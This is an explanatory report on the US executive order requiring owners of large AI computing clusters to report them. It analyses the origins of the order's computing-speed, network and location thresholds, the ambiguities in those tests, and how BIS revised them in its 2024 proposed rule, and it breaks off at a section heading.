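# US government reporting requirements for large AI computing clusters

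## What the reporting requirement was and where it came from

In October 2023, President Joe Biden directed the US Commerce Department to require anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a very large AI computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the federal government. The requirement was part of Executive Order 14110, a broad directive on artificial intelligence. It takes up one clause of the order's 36-page official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in the Federal Register.

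The Commerce Department only partly implemented the requirement. In January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to AI companies, and that September it proposed a standing rule requiring quarterly reports. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Because such an order instructs agencies, most cluster owners never had a regulation to comply with.

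The appeal of such reports was early notice. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), before the order only the companies knew the details of their largest training projects, and the government typically learned of a new model after its public announcement. A cluster has to be built before a model can be trained on it, so a list of clusters could in principle give earlier warning.

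### Clusters, chips and two ways of counting

A computing cluster is a group of networked machines that can work together on one computation. The machines in AI clusters contain specialized chips, many of them descended from the graphics processors in gaming computers. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of hardware that functions as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. They say most AI clusters are in large data centers because sending data over long distances reduces efficiency.

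Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes a huge number of operations, which are elementary calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for this work in 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, a training run that needs 10^26 operations would take about 3,200 years on one chip, or 116 days on ten thousand.

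Chips can train a model together efficiently only if they can exchange data quickly. Each chip handles a slice of the data or a slice of the model, and the chips have to exchange results before the next round of adjustments. On a slow network, expensive chips sit idle. Ten thousand chips in separate offices therefore can't replace a cluster, which is why the order set a minimum network speed as well as a minimum computing speed.

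Two quantities are easy to confuse here, partly because people write both as very large powers of ten. Operations per second (OP/s) measures how fast hardware can calculate. Training compute is the total number of operations that went into a particular model. The relation between them is simple:

training compute = peak operations per second × share of the peak actually achieved × seconds of training

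The order set default thresholds of 10^20 operations per second for clusters and 10^26 total operations for models. A cluster at its threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days at peak speed, or in about five weeks at a third of that speed.

So either trigger can apply without the other. A developer with a slower cluster can reach 10^26 operations by training for longer, and the owner of a cluster well over the speed threshold might never train a large model. The second case is not unusual, because clusters are also used to run finished models, which is called inference. Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference takes up most of the world's AI computing, and they cite an Amazon estimate that inference made up 90% of the workload in Amazon's cloud business. A cluster report gives a government an idea of what the owner could train, but the government needs reports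 about models to learn what the owner is training.

### The bureau that was to collect the reports

Within Commerce, the job went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is best known for export controls, the rules on which sensitive goods, including advanced AI chips, American companies may sell abroad. It also sends long questionnaires to industries that the military depends on. BIS says these surveys collect data on employment, finances, production and research that is unavailable from any other source.

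The bureau has surveyed a wide range of industries. In 2012 it began a survey of the space industry's supply chain with the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. According to BIS's *U.S. Space Industry 'Deep Dive'*, the survey was needed because the government had historically had little view of the supply chain's lower levels. Congress ordered a similar study of chipmaking, which the bureau carried out as BIS's *U.S. Microelectronics Industrial Base Assessment*. In 2017 the bureau surveyed makers of bare circuit boards. The BIS officials Botwin and Borisson (2018) presented those results at a trade show in *U.S. Bare Printed Circuit Board Industry Survey Results*, and listed the bureau's legal basis as section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law from 1950, and Executive Order 13603. Companies that receive such a survey must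 respond, and BIS cites section 705 when telling them so.

When Biden asked for reports on AI clusters, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had the staff, the forms and a legal theory. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, presented the new reports as building on a long history of defense industry surveys. The comparison is only partly fair, because the older surveys mostly covered a whole sector once for a particular study, while the AI reports were due every quarter. Whether the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows such recurring reports is disputed.

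### Section 4.2 in outline

The reporting duties are in section 4.2 of the order, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose them.

One duty required companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model's weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The order used the term for a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. The examples in the Federal Register text are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

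The other duty, which is the subject of this report, was set out in a much shorter clause. Companies, individuals and any "other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report that they had done so, along with each cluster's location and computing power. The clause did not require them to report what the cluster was for or who was using it.

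The order also does not directly define a large-scale computing cluster, and the term is not among the 33 entries in its list of definitions. Biden left the meaning to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to set technical conditions for models and clusters, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the default threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, machines in a single data center, and a network faster than 100 Gbit/s (billions of bits per second). In practice, this default served as the definition, so its wording matters.

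A separate part of section 4.2 directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Biden based these rules on emergency economic powers instead of the DPA. By default, a model was covered if its training required more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the conditions above.

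The order gives little explanation of why the government wanted the cluster reports in particular. BIS gave a reason later, in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It argued that the government needed to know how many American companies were developing dual-use foundation models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so, in order to judge whether to stimulate the models' development for defense purposes. This argument concerns industrial supply, whereas the people who had proposed cluster reporting in 2023 talked mostly about danger.

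### Where the idea came from

The earliest proposal that closely matches the requirement is in Senate testimony from April 19, 2023, six months before the order. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government, advised a subcommittee on how the Defense Department should handle AI. To keep advanced systems from bad actors, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recommended using the DPA to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His one-sentence recommendation contained most of the later design, including the choice of law.

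Five months later, his colleague Jeff Alstott presented a longer list to another Senate subcommittee. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) argued that oversight had to cover AI's whole life cycle, starting with "large concentrations of AI hardware", because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. He wanted the owners of large clusters to report them, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation on them.

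| | Trigger for clusters | Trigger for models | Customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April 2023 | more than 1,000 AI chips | training run of more than 10^27 bit operations; model with more than 100 billion parameters | all customers training large models, through Defense Department cloud contracts |
| Alstott, September 2023 | more than 10,000 advanced AI chips | more than 10^26 operations (for security rules) | anyone running a very large computation on a reported cluster |
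| 2023 order, defaults | 10^20 OP/s, one data center, network over 100 Gbit/s | more than 10^26 operations | foreign customers of US cloud providers |

Alstott had proposed his figure for models as a trigger for security rules, and the order used the same figure to trigger reporting. For clusters, both RAND witnesses based the trigger on the number of chips, while the order based it on operations per second. The public record doesn't appear to explain this change, but an obvious reason is that chips get faster, so a fixed number of them provides more computing power every year.

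Identity checks by cloud providers had a separate origin. Banks have long had to verify their clients' identities under "know your customer" rules, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already suggested something similar for AI. Egan and Heim (2023) developed the idea in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, in the same month as the order. They started from a gap in the export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from legally buying advanced American chips but not from renting them over the internet. American cloud providers had no duty to find out who was renting. Egan and Heim proposed a threshold in total operations, which providers could calculate from the chip-hours on their customers' bills. They also preferred monitoring to a ban on Chinese customers, because a provider can cut off a cloud account at any time but nobody can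 take back an exported chip.

Some proposals go further and would register the chips themselves. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, along with mandatory reports on training compute from developers and cloud providers. Their paper came out in February 2024, too late to have shaped the order, and they disagreed among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable. They also worried that a government file of strategically valuable computing data would be a prime target for spies, a concern that applies directly to the order.

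Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. The fullest account of that report in an official document is a hostile letter that Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent to Matheny in September 2024. According to Cruz (2024), Politico found that a RAND senior information scientist (the title Alstott gave in his testimony) and other RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two sides seem to agree that RAND contributed but disagree about how much.

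Cruz also claimed that the order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations, which is too strong for section 4.2. Alstott wanted cybersecurity standards for large clusters and independent reviews that could hold back an unsafe model. Under section 4.2, Commerce only receives information from cluster owners and test results for models, and it has no power to hold a model back. The reporting provisions are still similar, and this is better evidence of RAND's influence than the second-hand account of who drafted what, though it doesn't show who had the idea first. Before joining RAND, Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology policy in the White House, where the proposal may already have been circulating.

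Cruz's larger complaint was about the money and motives behind the order, which he argued protected established AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had supported RAND's work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the order, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Matheny also sat on a trust that helps oversee the AI company Anthropic. Whatever its merits for the rest of the order, Cruz's charge of protecting established companies fits the reporting requirements poorly, because BIS expected them to apply only to well-resourced technology companies.

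### Timeline

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110. Commerce has 90 days to impose the reporting duties.
- January 26, 2024: BIS issues its mandatory survey, two days before the deadline, to companies it has identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. It later calls this a pilot survey.
- September 11, 2024: The Federal Register carries BIS's proposed rule for quarterly reports on large models and clusters, two days after the bureau released it.
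- October 11, 2024: The period for public comments on the proposed rule closes.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes the order on the first day of his second term.

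## The computing-speed threshold and how many chips it meant

By default, the 2023 order covered a cluster if it passed tests for network speed and co-location and also had a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 (a hundred billion billion) integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI". A chip has no single speed, and the order did not say how to count its operations. Depending on the owner's method, the threshold fell anywhere between about 25,000 and 101,000 Nvidia H100s.

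### What the wording covered

The official text of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines both integer and floating-point operations. Integer operations involve only whole numbers, while floating-point operations involve numbers in a kind of scientific notation, with a string of digits and an exponent. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, but that could change, and an owner couldn't escape a rule covering both by switching. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) advised the European Union to write "operations" instead of "floating-point operations" in its AI law, partly to keep the same flexibility.

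The "theoretical maximum" is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each. Real clusters run well below it because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that a developer who had worked hard on efficiency would get 40% of the top speed out of H100s. He also cited Google's figure of about 46% for its PaLM language model.

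A cluster's maximum speed is still more practical to regulate than its achieved speed. An owner can calculate the maximum from purchase records before switching the cluster on, whereas the achieved speed changes with every model and software update. Regulating the maximum also gives nobody a reason to run a cluster inefficiently. The drawback is that the owner has to get each chip's top speed from its manufacturer, and manufacturers publish several top speeds for the same chip.

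### Number formats and sparsity

The number format is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Fewer bits make each number less precise, but the chip can move and multiply more numbers at once. Nvidia (2022) explained that on the H100, an 8-bit format takes half the storage of a 16-bit one and runs twice as fast. One of the H100's 8-bit formats has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. This is too imprecise for accounting but often good enough for a neural network. The H100 can also switch between 8 and 16 bits from one layer of a model to the next, to preserve accuracy.

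Sparsity doubles the advertised speed again. If a model's weights contain zeros in a regular pattern, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. Nvidia labels the result "effective" speed, since it includes work that the chip skipped. The feature has little use in training, so Clark halves the data-sheet figure, and complains that the data sheet doesn't contain enough information for readers to know to do this.

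The 2023 order does not specify a number format or mention sparsity. The week Biden signed it, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics noted that the government might mean 64, 32, 16 or even 8 bits, and guessed 16 because AI companies usually report performance in that format.

The omission is odd, because BIS had dealt with the same problem a year earlier. Its October 2022 export controls, as quoted in a summary by the accounting firm KPMG, defined a supercomputer as a system with a "maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a given volume. (A petaflop is 10^15 floating-point operations per second.) The 2023 order used nearly the same phrase but left out the number of bits.

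### How many H100s

For the SXM version of the H100, which goes into large servers, Nvidia lists 1,979 teraflops at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits. A teraflop is 10^12 operations per second. Both figures include sparsity, so the ordinary 16-bit speed is half of 1,979 teraflops, or about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second. Dividing the threshold by that speed gives the number of chips:

10^20 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 101,000 chips

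Each doubling of the speed halves the number of chips.

| How the owner counts | Speed of one H100 (OP/s) | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, without sparsity | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 |
| 16 bits, with sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| 8 bits, without sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| 8 bits, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,300 |

A cluster of 60,000 H100s in one building is at about 60% of the threshold by the ordinary 16-bit count, so its owner has nothing to report, but it exceeds the threshold by any of the other counts.

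*The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, put the threshold at "around 50,000" H100s using 16-bit numbers. A footnote bases the estimate on a speed of 1,979 teraflops per chip, which is the 16-bit figure with sparsity, a feature that developers rarely use in training. Without sparsity, the number of chips doubles. The estimate is defensible only by coincidence, because 8-bit training without sparsity gives the same answer.

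The version of the chip matters too, though less. The H100 NVL is somewhat slower than the SXM, so an owner would need about 120,000 of them at 16 bits without sparsity, or about 320,000 of the previous-generation A100.

At 64 bits, a format for scientific computing, an H100 SXM reaches at most 67 teraflops, which would put the threshold at 1.5 million chips. The words "for training AI" presumably rule out using the 64-bit speed, since developers don't train large language models at 64 bits. But they don't settle the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit speeds. Clark noted that several leading labs, including Inflection, had already trained models with 8-bit numbers.

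### Newer chips

The choice of format matters more with newer chips, which also have a 4-bit format. Nvidia scheduled its Rubin chip for the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Rubin can train at 35 petaflops in 4 bits, 3.5 times the speed of Blackwell, the main generation of 2025. A Blackwell chip therefore does about 10 petaflops in 4 bits, and 10,000 of them reach the threshold.

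For Rubin itself, Wccftech published a table of speeds by format, from which the chip counts follow.

| Format | Speed of one Rubin chip (OP/s) | Rubin chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |
| 8-bit floating-point, training | 17.5 × 10^15 | 5,700 |
| 4-bit floating-point, training | 35 × 10^15 | 2,900 |
| 4-bit floating-point, inference | 50 × 10^15 | 2,000 |
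| 8-bit integer | 0.25 × 10^15 | 400,000 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes 40 racks at the 4-bit training speed and about 350 at 16 bits.

Rubin's headline speed of 50 petaflops is the wrong figure to use because it is for running models, while the order's test was about training them. Lockwood's notes on the chip also list it as a figure with sparsity. An H100 handles 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers equally fast, but a Rubin chip is 70 times slower with the integers. A rule that said only "8 bits" would therefore still leave a Rubin owner with two very different speeds.

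Part of the fall in the chip count comes from chips being faster at the same precision. A Rubin chip does about four times as much 16-bit work as an H100, so about a quarter as many chips make an equally fast cluster. A threshold in operations per second is meant to track this change. The rest of the fall comes from narrower number formats, and it reflects a more capable cluster only if a developer can train an equally good model in 4 bits.

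### What the 2024 proposed rule changed

BIS clarified some of this in a proposed rule published in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). To be reportable, a cluster needed a theoretical maximum speed "greater than" 10^20 operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity".

The change to "greater than" made little practical difference because the order's default, which literally covered a cluster with a capacity of exactly 10^20, made sense only as a minimum. Excluding sparsity mattered more. It left two possible chip counts for the H100, 101,000 at 16-bit precision or 50,500 at 8-bit.

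BIS also added a note specifying that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which it described as the industry convention. Nvidia's published speeds already follow this convention. The calculation is the basic step in a neural network, and AI chips do it as a single combined step. An owner who counted it as one operation would halve the calculated speed of every chip, which would raise the threshold to about 202,000 H100s at 16 bits. Someone reading the 2023 order very literally could instead count three operations, because its definition covered "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, and storing the result is an assignment.

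The rule still did not specify a number format. The most natural reading of "theoretical maximum" is probably the speed in the fastest format in which the hardware can train a model. For the H100, that format is 8 bits, which puts the threshold at 50,500 chips. An owner could argue for 16 bits instead, because companies normally reported performance in that format. The choice changes the number of chips needed to reach the threshold by a factor of two for the H100 and almost nine for Rubin. If the fastest format counts, each narrower format that Nvidia introduces brings smaller clusters under the rule without BIS amending it.

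The gap would also have affected the reports. The order required owners to state each cluster's total computing power, and under its wording two owners of identical H100 clusters could have given figures that differed by a factor of four. BIS could have fixed this in the questions it planned to send owners, because the proposed rule let it prescribe the form of their answers. It couldn't have fixed the same problem in the reporting threshold this way, because owners had to decide whether the rule applied to them before they received any questions.

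The simplest fix would have been to specify a number format. Another would have been to multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits, as BIS does in its export controls on AI chips. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8, so its score is roughly the same either way and its owner gains nothing from the choice of format.

Some later proposals use the H100 as the unit. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines a proposed international agreement under which owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Applying this limit to other chips requires choosing a number format for the comparison. At 16 bits, 16 H100s equal about 50 A100s, the number Rahman puts in a single unregistered group. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format, so if the comparison used the H100's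 8-bit speed and the A100's 16-bit speed, the limit would be about 100 A100s.

Rahman also recommends a threshold for the memory attached to the chips. In that study's simulations, the best hardware for avoiding a speed threshold was often the A100, which is cheap and has a lot of memory for its speed. A chip's memory capacity also doesn't depend on which number format the owner uses.

### How the speed relates to the model threshold

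At full speed, a cluster exactly at the computing-speed threshold would reach the model threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% of full speed, it would take about 29 days.

Clark estimated that such a run would cost roughly $104 million. At 8 bits without sparsity, an H100 at 40% utilization performs about 8 × 10^14 operations per second. The run then takes 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost about $69 million at $2 each. Clark added 50% for bugs and failures. Without that allowance, 50,000 chips would finish in 694 hours, which is the same 29 days.

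These times hold only if the developer trains in the number format used for the count. A cluster of 25,300 H100s reaches 10^20 operations per second only at 8 bits with sparsity. If the developer trains at 16 bits without sparsity, the cluster's maximum speed is a quarter of that, and at 40% of that lower maximum the run takes about 116 days.

The model threshold itself doesn't have the format problem, because the number of operations in a training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data. Rahman uses the standard estimate:

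training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes roughly 10^26 operations. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones lets the chips finish sooner but doesn't change that total. The choice of number format could therefore determine whether a cluster owner had to report, but not whether a model developer did.

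A 2024 KSL news story, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, mixed up the thresholds for total operations and computing speed. It described 10^26 operations as 100 septillion calculations "each second". A cluster that fast would need about 100 billion H100s at 16-bit precision.

### Why 10^20?

Neither the order nor the proposed rule explains the choice of 10^20, and there doesn't appear to be an official public explanation elsewhere. The reason for choosing 10^26 for models is slightly better documented. Morrison Foerster repeats a report in *Time* that a Biden administration official described the figure as high enough to leave out current models but likely to catch the next generation. Heim similarly understood it as a judgment that no model existing at the time had capabilities of significant concern, even allowing for later improvements to it.

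The nearest thing to a rationale for the cluster threshold comes from outside the government. Sastry and colleagues describe the reports as covering clusters that could be used for training runs above the model threshold. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since a cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take exactly a million seconds to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. That the drafters had this in mind is still an inference.

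If the threshold was meant to catch every cluster that could train a reportable model, it was too high. A developer willing to train for 90 days at 40% utilization needs only 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 32,500 H100s at 16 bits. That developer would have to report the model but not the cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud providers could probably learn to detect such a training run from billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware.

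Later proposals for international agreements mostly go much lower. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, and three include a speed above which a cluster would need a license or monitoring. One sets it at 10^18 operations per second and another at 10^17, which is about 100 H100s at 16 bits. The lowest is the limit of 16 H100s that Rahman examined. The proposal with the 10^18 threshold would also prohibit clusters above 10^20, the speed at which the 2023 order only required a report.

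## The network-speed and single-site tests

An owner must know which chips belong to a cluster before adding up their speeds and comparing the total with the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. If a company had 200,000 AI chips in thirty cities, they could count as one cluster, as thirty, or as none, depending on how the machines are connected and, under the 2023 order, on where they are.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls fast connections between chips essential for training frontier models with current methods. As a rough illustration, a model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each comes to 16 trillion bits, and the machines have to exchange about that much data after each round of adjustments. A single 400 Gbit/s link would carry it in 40 seconds, while a 1 Gbit/s office connection would need almost four and a half hours. Real clusters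 divide the work among thousands of links, so each exchange is much quicker, but with 1 Gbit/s links it would still take 400 times as long, and a training run has many thousands of rounds.

The network test is meant to exclude a warehouse of servers on office-speed connections, which could run thousands of small, separate jobs but couldn't train a large model in a reasonable time.

### What "transitively connected" means

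Both the order and the 2024 proposed rule required machines to be "transitively connected", but neither defined the term. In mathematics, a relation is transitive if A is related to C whenever A is related to B and B is related to C.

Suppose machine A has a 400 Gbit/s link to machine B, and B has another to machine C, but A and C have no direct link. All three belong to the same cluster because data can travel from A to C through B using only fast links. If the link between B and C ran at only 50 Gbit/s, the cluster would include A and B but not C.

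The rule has to include the word "transitively" because machines in a data center rarely connect to each other directly. They plug into switches, which pass data to other switches. Without the word, an owner could argue that no two machines in the building were connected.

But a single fast link is then enough to merge two clusters. For example, an owner might have two halls with 60,000 H100s each, where every chip has its own 400 Gbit/s link. Each hall is at about 60% of the computing-speed threshold by the ordinary 16-bit count. If the owner runs one 400 Gbit/s cable between the halls, they become a single cluster of 120,000 H100s under the literal wording, which puts them over the threshold. The cable would be almost useless for training, because sharing it among 60,000 chips gives each about 7 Mbit/s, less than many home internet connections.

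Bisection bandwidth is a better measure for this. Network engineers calculate it by dividing the machines into two equal halves at the network's weakest point and adding up the capacity of all the links between the halves. The two halls would have very low bisection bandwidth. Neither the order nor the proposed rule used this measure.

### What BIS changed

| | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
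| Location | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | no condition |
| Connection | "transitively connected by data center networking" | the same words |
| Network speed | "over 100 Gbit/s" | "greater than 300 Gbit/s" |

The higher speed threshold excludes some clusters from the rule, while dropping the location condition can bring others in. BIS gave no reason for either change. In the Federal Register preamble, it describes the rule as including the order's technical conditions, then invites comments on "updated" conditions without pointing out the differences. The wording of the test in the preamble also differs slightly, with "networking" instead of "data center networking", which matters for distant sites.

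The changes were easy to miss. In *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the law firm Akin Gump gave the new speed but told clients that the thresholds came from the 2023 order. Another firm, Mayer Brown (2024), noted the increase from 100 to 300 Gbit/s in a footnote.

California legislators had also left out the location condition in their AI safety bill, SB 1047. The bill defined a computing cluster in nearly the same words as the order, including the 100 Gbit/s figure (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*), so its drafters probably started from the order's text. The governor vetoed it on September 29, 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*), less than three weeks after BIS published its proposal.

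### Which clusters the higher speed removed

The fast links that data centers commonly used in 2023 and 2024 ran at 100, 200 or 400 Gbit/s. If speed means the speed of one link, the thresholds sort them as follows:

| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s (2023 order)? | Over 300 Gbit/s (2024 proposed rule)? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | no | no |
| 200 Gbit/s | yes | no |
| 400 Gbit/s | yes | yes |

The order required a speed over 100 Gbit/s, so a link of exactly 100 Gbit/s does not meet its test. The increase to 300 Gbit/s excluded clusters built with 200 Gbit/s links.

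That was roughly the difference between two generations of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's standard A100 server connected to the rest of a cluster through 200 Gbit/s links, and its H100 server used 400 Gbit/s links. But hardly any A100 cluster could have been affected, because reaching the computing-speed threshold took about 320,000 A100s at 16-bit precision. Meta's Research SuperCluster, one of the largest A100 systems, had 16,000.

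More realistically, an owner might build a very large cluster of newer chips on a cheaper network, mainly to run trained models. BIS may have wanted to exclude such clusters, but that is a guess.

### Per link, per chip or per machine

This assumes that an owner counts the speed of each link separately. BIS didn't specify that, and it didn't define "machine". AI servers usually contain several chips and have several network links, so the result of the speed test depends on how the owner counts.

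| Server | Speed per link (Gbit/s) | Per chip | Per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX A100: 8 chips, 8 links | 200 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Nvidia DGX H100: 8 chips, 8 links | 400 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Amazon P5: 8 H100s, 32 links | 100 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Hypothetical server: 8 chips, 1 link | 400 | 50 | 400 |

Grammatically, the natural reading is speed per machine, because the network connects "a set of machines". On that reading, all four servers pass both tests, and the increase from 100 to 300 Gbit/s would have made almost no difference to AI clusters. The change makes more sense if BIS was thinking of individual links, which is how engineers usually quote network speeds.

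The problem with counting by link is that it misses Amazon's P5. The P5 has as much network capacity as Nvidia's H100 server, but Amazon divides that capacity among 32 links of 100 Gbit/s each, so a P5 cluster of any size would not meet even the order's test. Any other owner could avoid reporting in the same way, by installing four slower links instead of one fast one. Conversely, the hypothetical server would meet the test because its single link is fast enough, even though eight chips have to share it.

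Speed per chip would have been the most sensible measure, because chips sit idle when data arrives late. The closest proposal in the public comments came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI (2024) asked BIS to collect an inventory of the chips in each cluster and the specifications of the connections between them. BIS could have used those answers to judge how well each reported cluster could train a model, but they wouldn't have helped an owner of P5 servers decide whether to report.

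### Chips with their own interconnect

Some chips exchange most of their data over a separate network that the manufacturer builds for them. Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own data centers, connect directly to neighboring chips in groups called pods. These connections are much faster than 300 Gbit/s per chip. It is less clear whether they count as "data center networking", because that phrase usually refers to the general network of switches and cables that joins servers.

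If a pod's internal connections don't count, the test ignores what makes the pod good at training, and the result depends on a slower network that the chips use less. This is very unlikely to have been the intention. The preamble's broader term, "networking," would easily cover these connections.

The question mattered less in 2024 than it might seem, because one pod was far below the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A pod of TPU v5p chips, which Google introduced in December 2023, has 8,960 chips, each with a speed of 459 teraflops at 16 bits, for a total of about 4.1 × 10^18 operations per second. It takes 25 such pods to reach the threshold, and whether they counted as one cluster or 25 small ones would have depended on the speed of the ordinary data center network between them. A pod of Google's Ironwood chips, from 2025, has 9,216 chips and reaches about 4.25 × 10^19 operations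 per second at 8 bits, so three pods are enough to reach the threshold.

Pods can also prevent people from building a large cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes chips that a manufacturer would lock into fixed groups, with fast connections inside each group and very limited ones outside it. If the outside links were slower than the threshold, each group would count separately. This would be correct, because the owner couldn't combine the groups to train a large model.

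### Several buildings on one campus

The order's phrase "a single datacenter" could mean one building or a whole site, and the industry uses the term both ways. *Data Centers 2026* (2026), from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, reports that its author ranked the world's largest data centers by individual building in 2010 but had switched to campuses with several buildings by 2015.

Suppose the two halls with 60,000 H100s each are separate buildings on the same campus, with enough fiber between them to train one model. If "data center" means a campus, the owner has one cluster of 120,000 H100s and has to report it. If it means a building, the owner has two clusters below the threshold and reports neither, even though the technical capability is the same. Under that reading, a company planning a new campus could have avoided the requirement by putting up two medium-sized buildings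 instead of a large one.

Under the proposed rule, the buildings form one cluster if the connections between them are fast enough. This is a much better match for what the owner can do with the chips, and BIS's change improved this case more clearly than any other here.

### Distant sites

The location condition already did not match training practice when Biden signed the order. Five weeks later, Google disclosed that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, on TPUs in multiple data centers.

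Training across sites has since become more common. *Data Centers 2026* describes it as a growing focus for the industry and reports a ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis that treats groups of linked campuses as single "AI supercomputers". Google has the top two, around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Columbus sites have more than a gigawatt of computing capacity, about half of it for AI. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks individual campuses, instead expects an Amazon campus in Indiana to be the first to reach a gigawatt. SemiAnalysis ranks that campus fourth. The two groups probably disagree partly because they define a site differently.

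The sites don't have to be in the same region. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked a new data center in Atlanta with one in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 km away, to train models together. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel that distance, 10,000 times as long as it takes to travel 100 meters within a data center. Adding fiber carries more data per second but doesn't shorten the delay. Developers can work around the delay by having each site do more calculations between exchanges. Neither version of the test set a limit on delay.

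Under the order's default, each of these data centers would have counted separately. Under the proposed rule, whether they count together depends on the meaning of "data center networking". On a narrow reading, the phrase means the network inside a data center, and long-distance fiber doesn't count. But that reading would keep most of the effect of the location condition that BIS deleted, which seems unlikely to be what BIS intended. The broader reading, in which any fast network between data centers also counts, better fits the deletion and the wording of the preamble.

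The broader reading, though, would cover too much. Large cloud companies already connect their data centers with links much faster than 300 Gbit/s for ordinary traffic such as backups and video. Since connection is transitive, all of a company's suitably connected AI chips, on every continent, could form one cluster under a literal reading. The threshold would then apply to the company's whole fleet, and the company would have to report a list of cities as the cluster's "location". BIS would have needed to specify how much capacity between two sites makes them one cluster, and the bisection measure is one way to do that.

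Splitting a cluster between sites wouldn't have exempted a model from being reported to BIS, because the duty to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations has no location condition in the Federal Register text of the order. By default, the separate duty on American cloud providers with foreign customers covered a model only if the customer trained it on a cluster in a single data center. It would not have covered a foreign customer who rented chips in two data centers for one training run, and BIS's September 2024 proposal didn't address that part of the order.

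BIS would also have had to rely on owners' own reports of how their machines were connected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules based on computing thresholds provide no independent technical way to detect a training run that a developer has spread across reporting boundaries.

### Clusters that only run models

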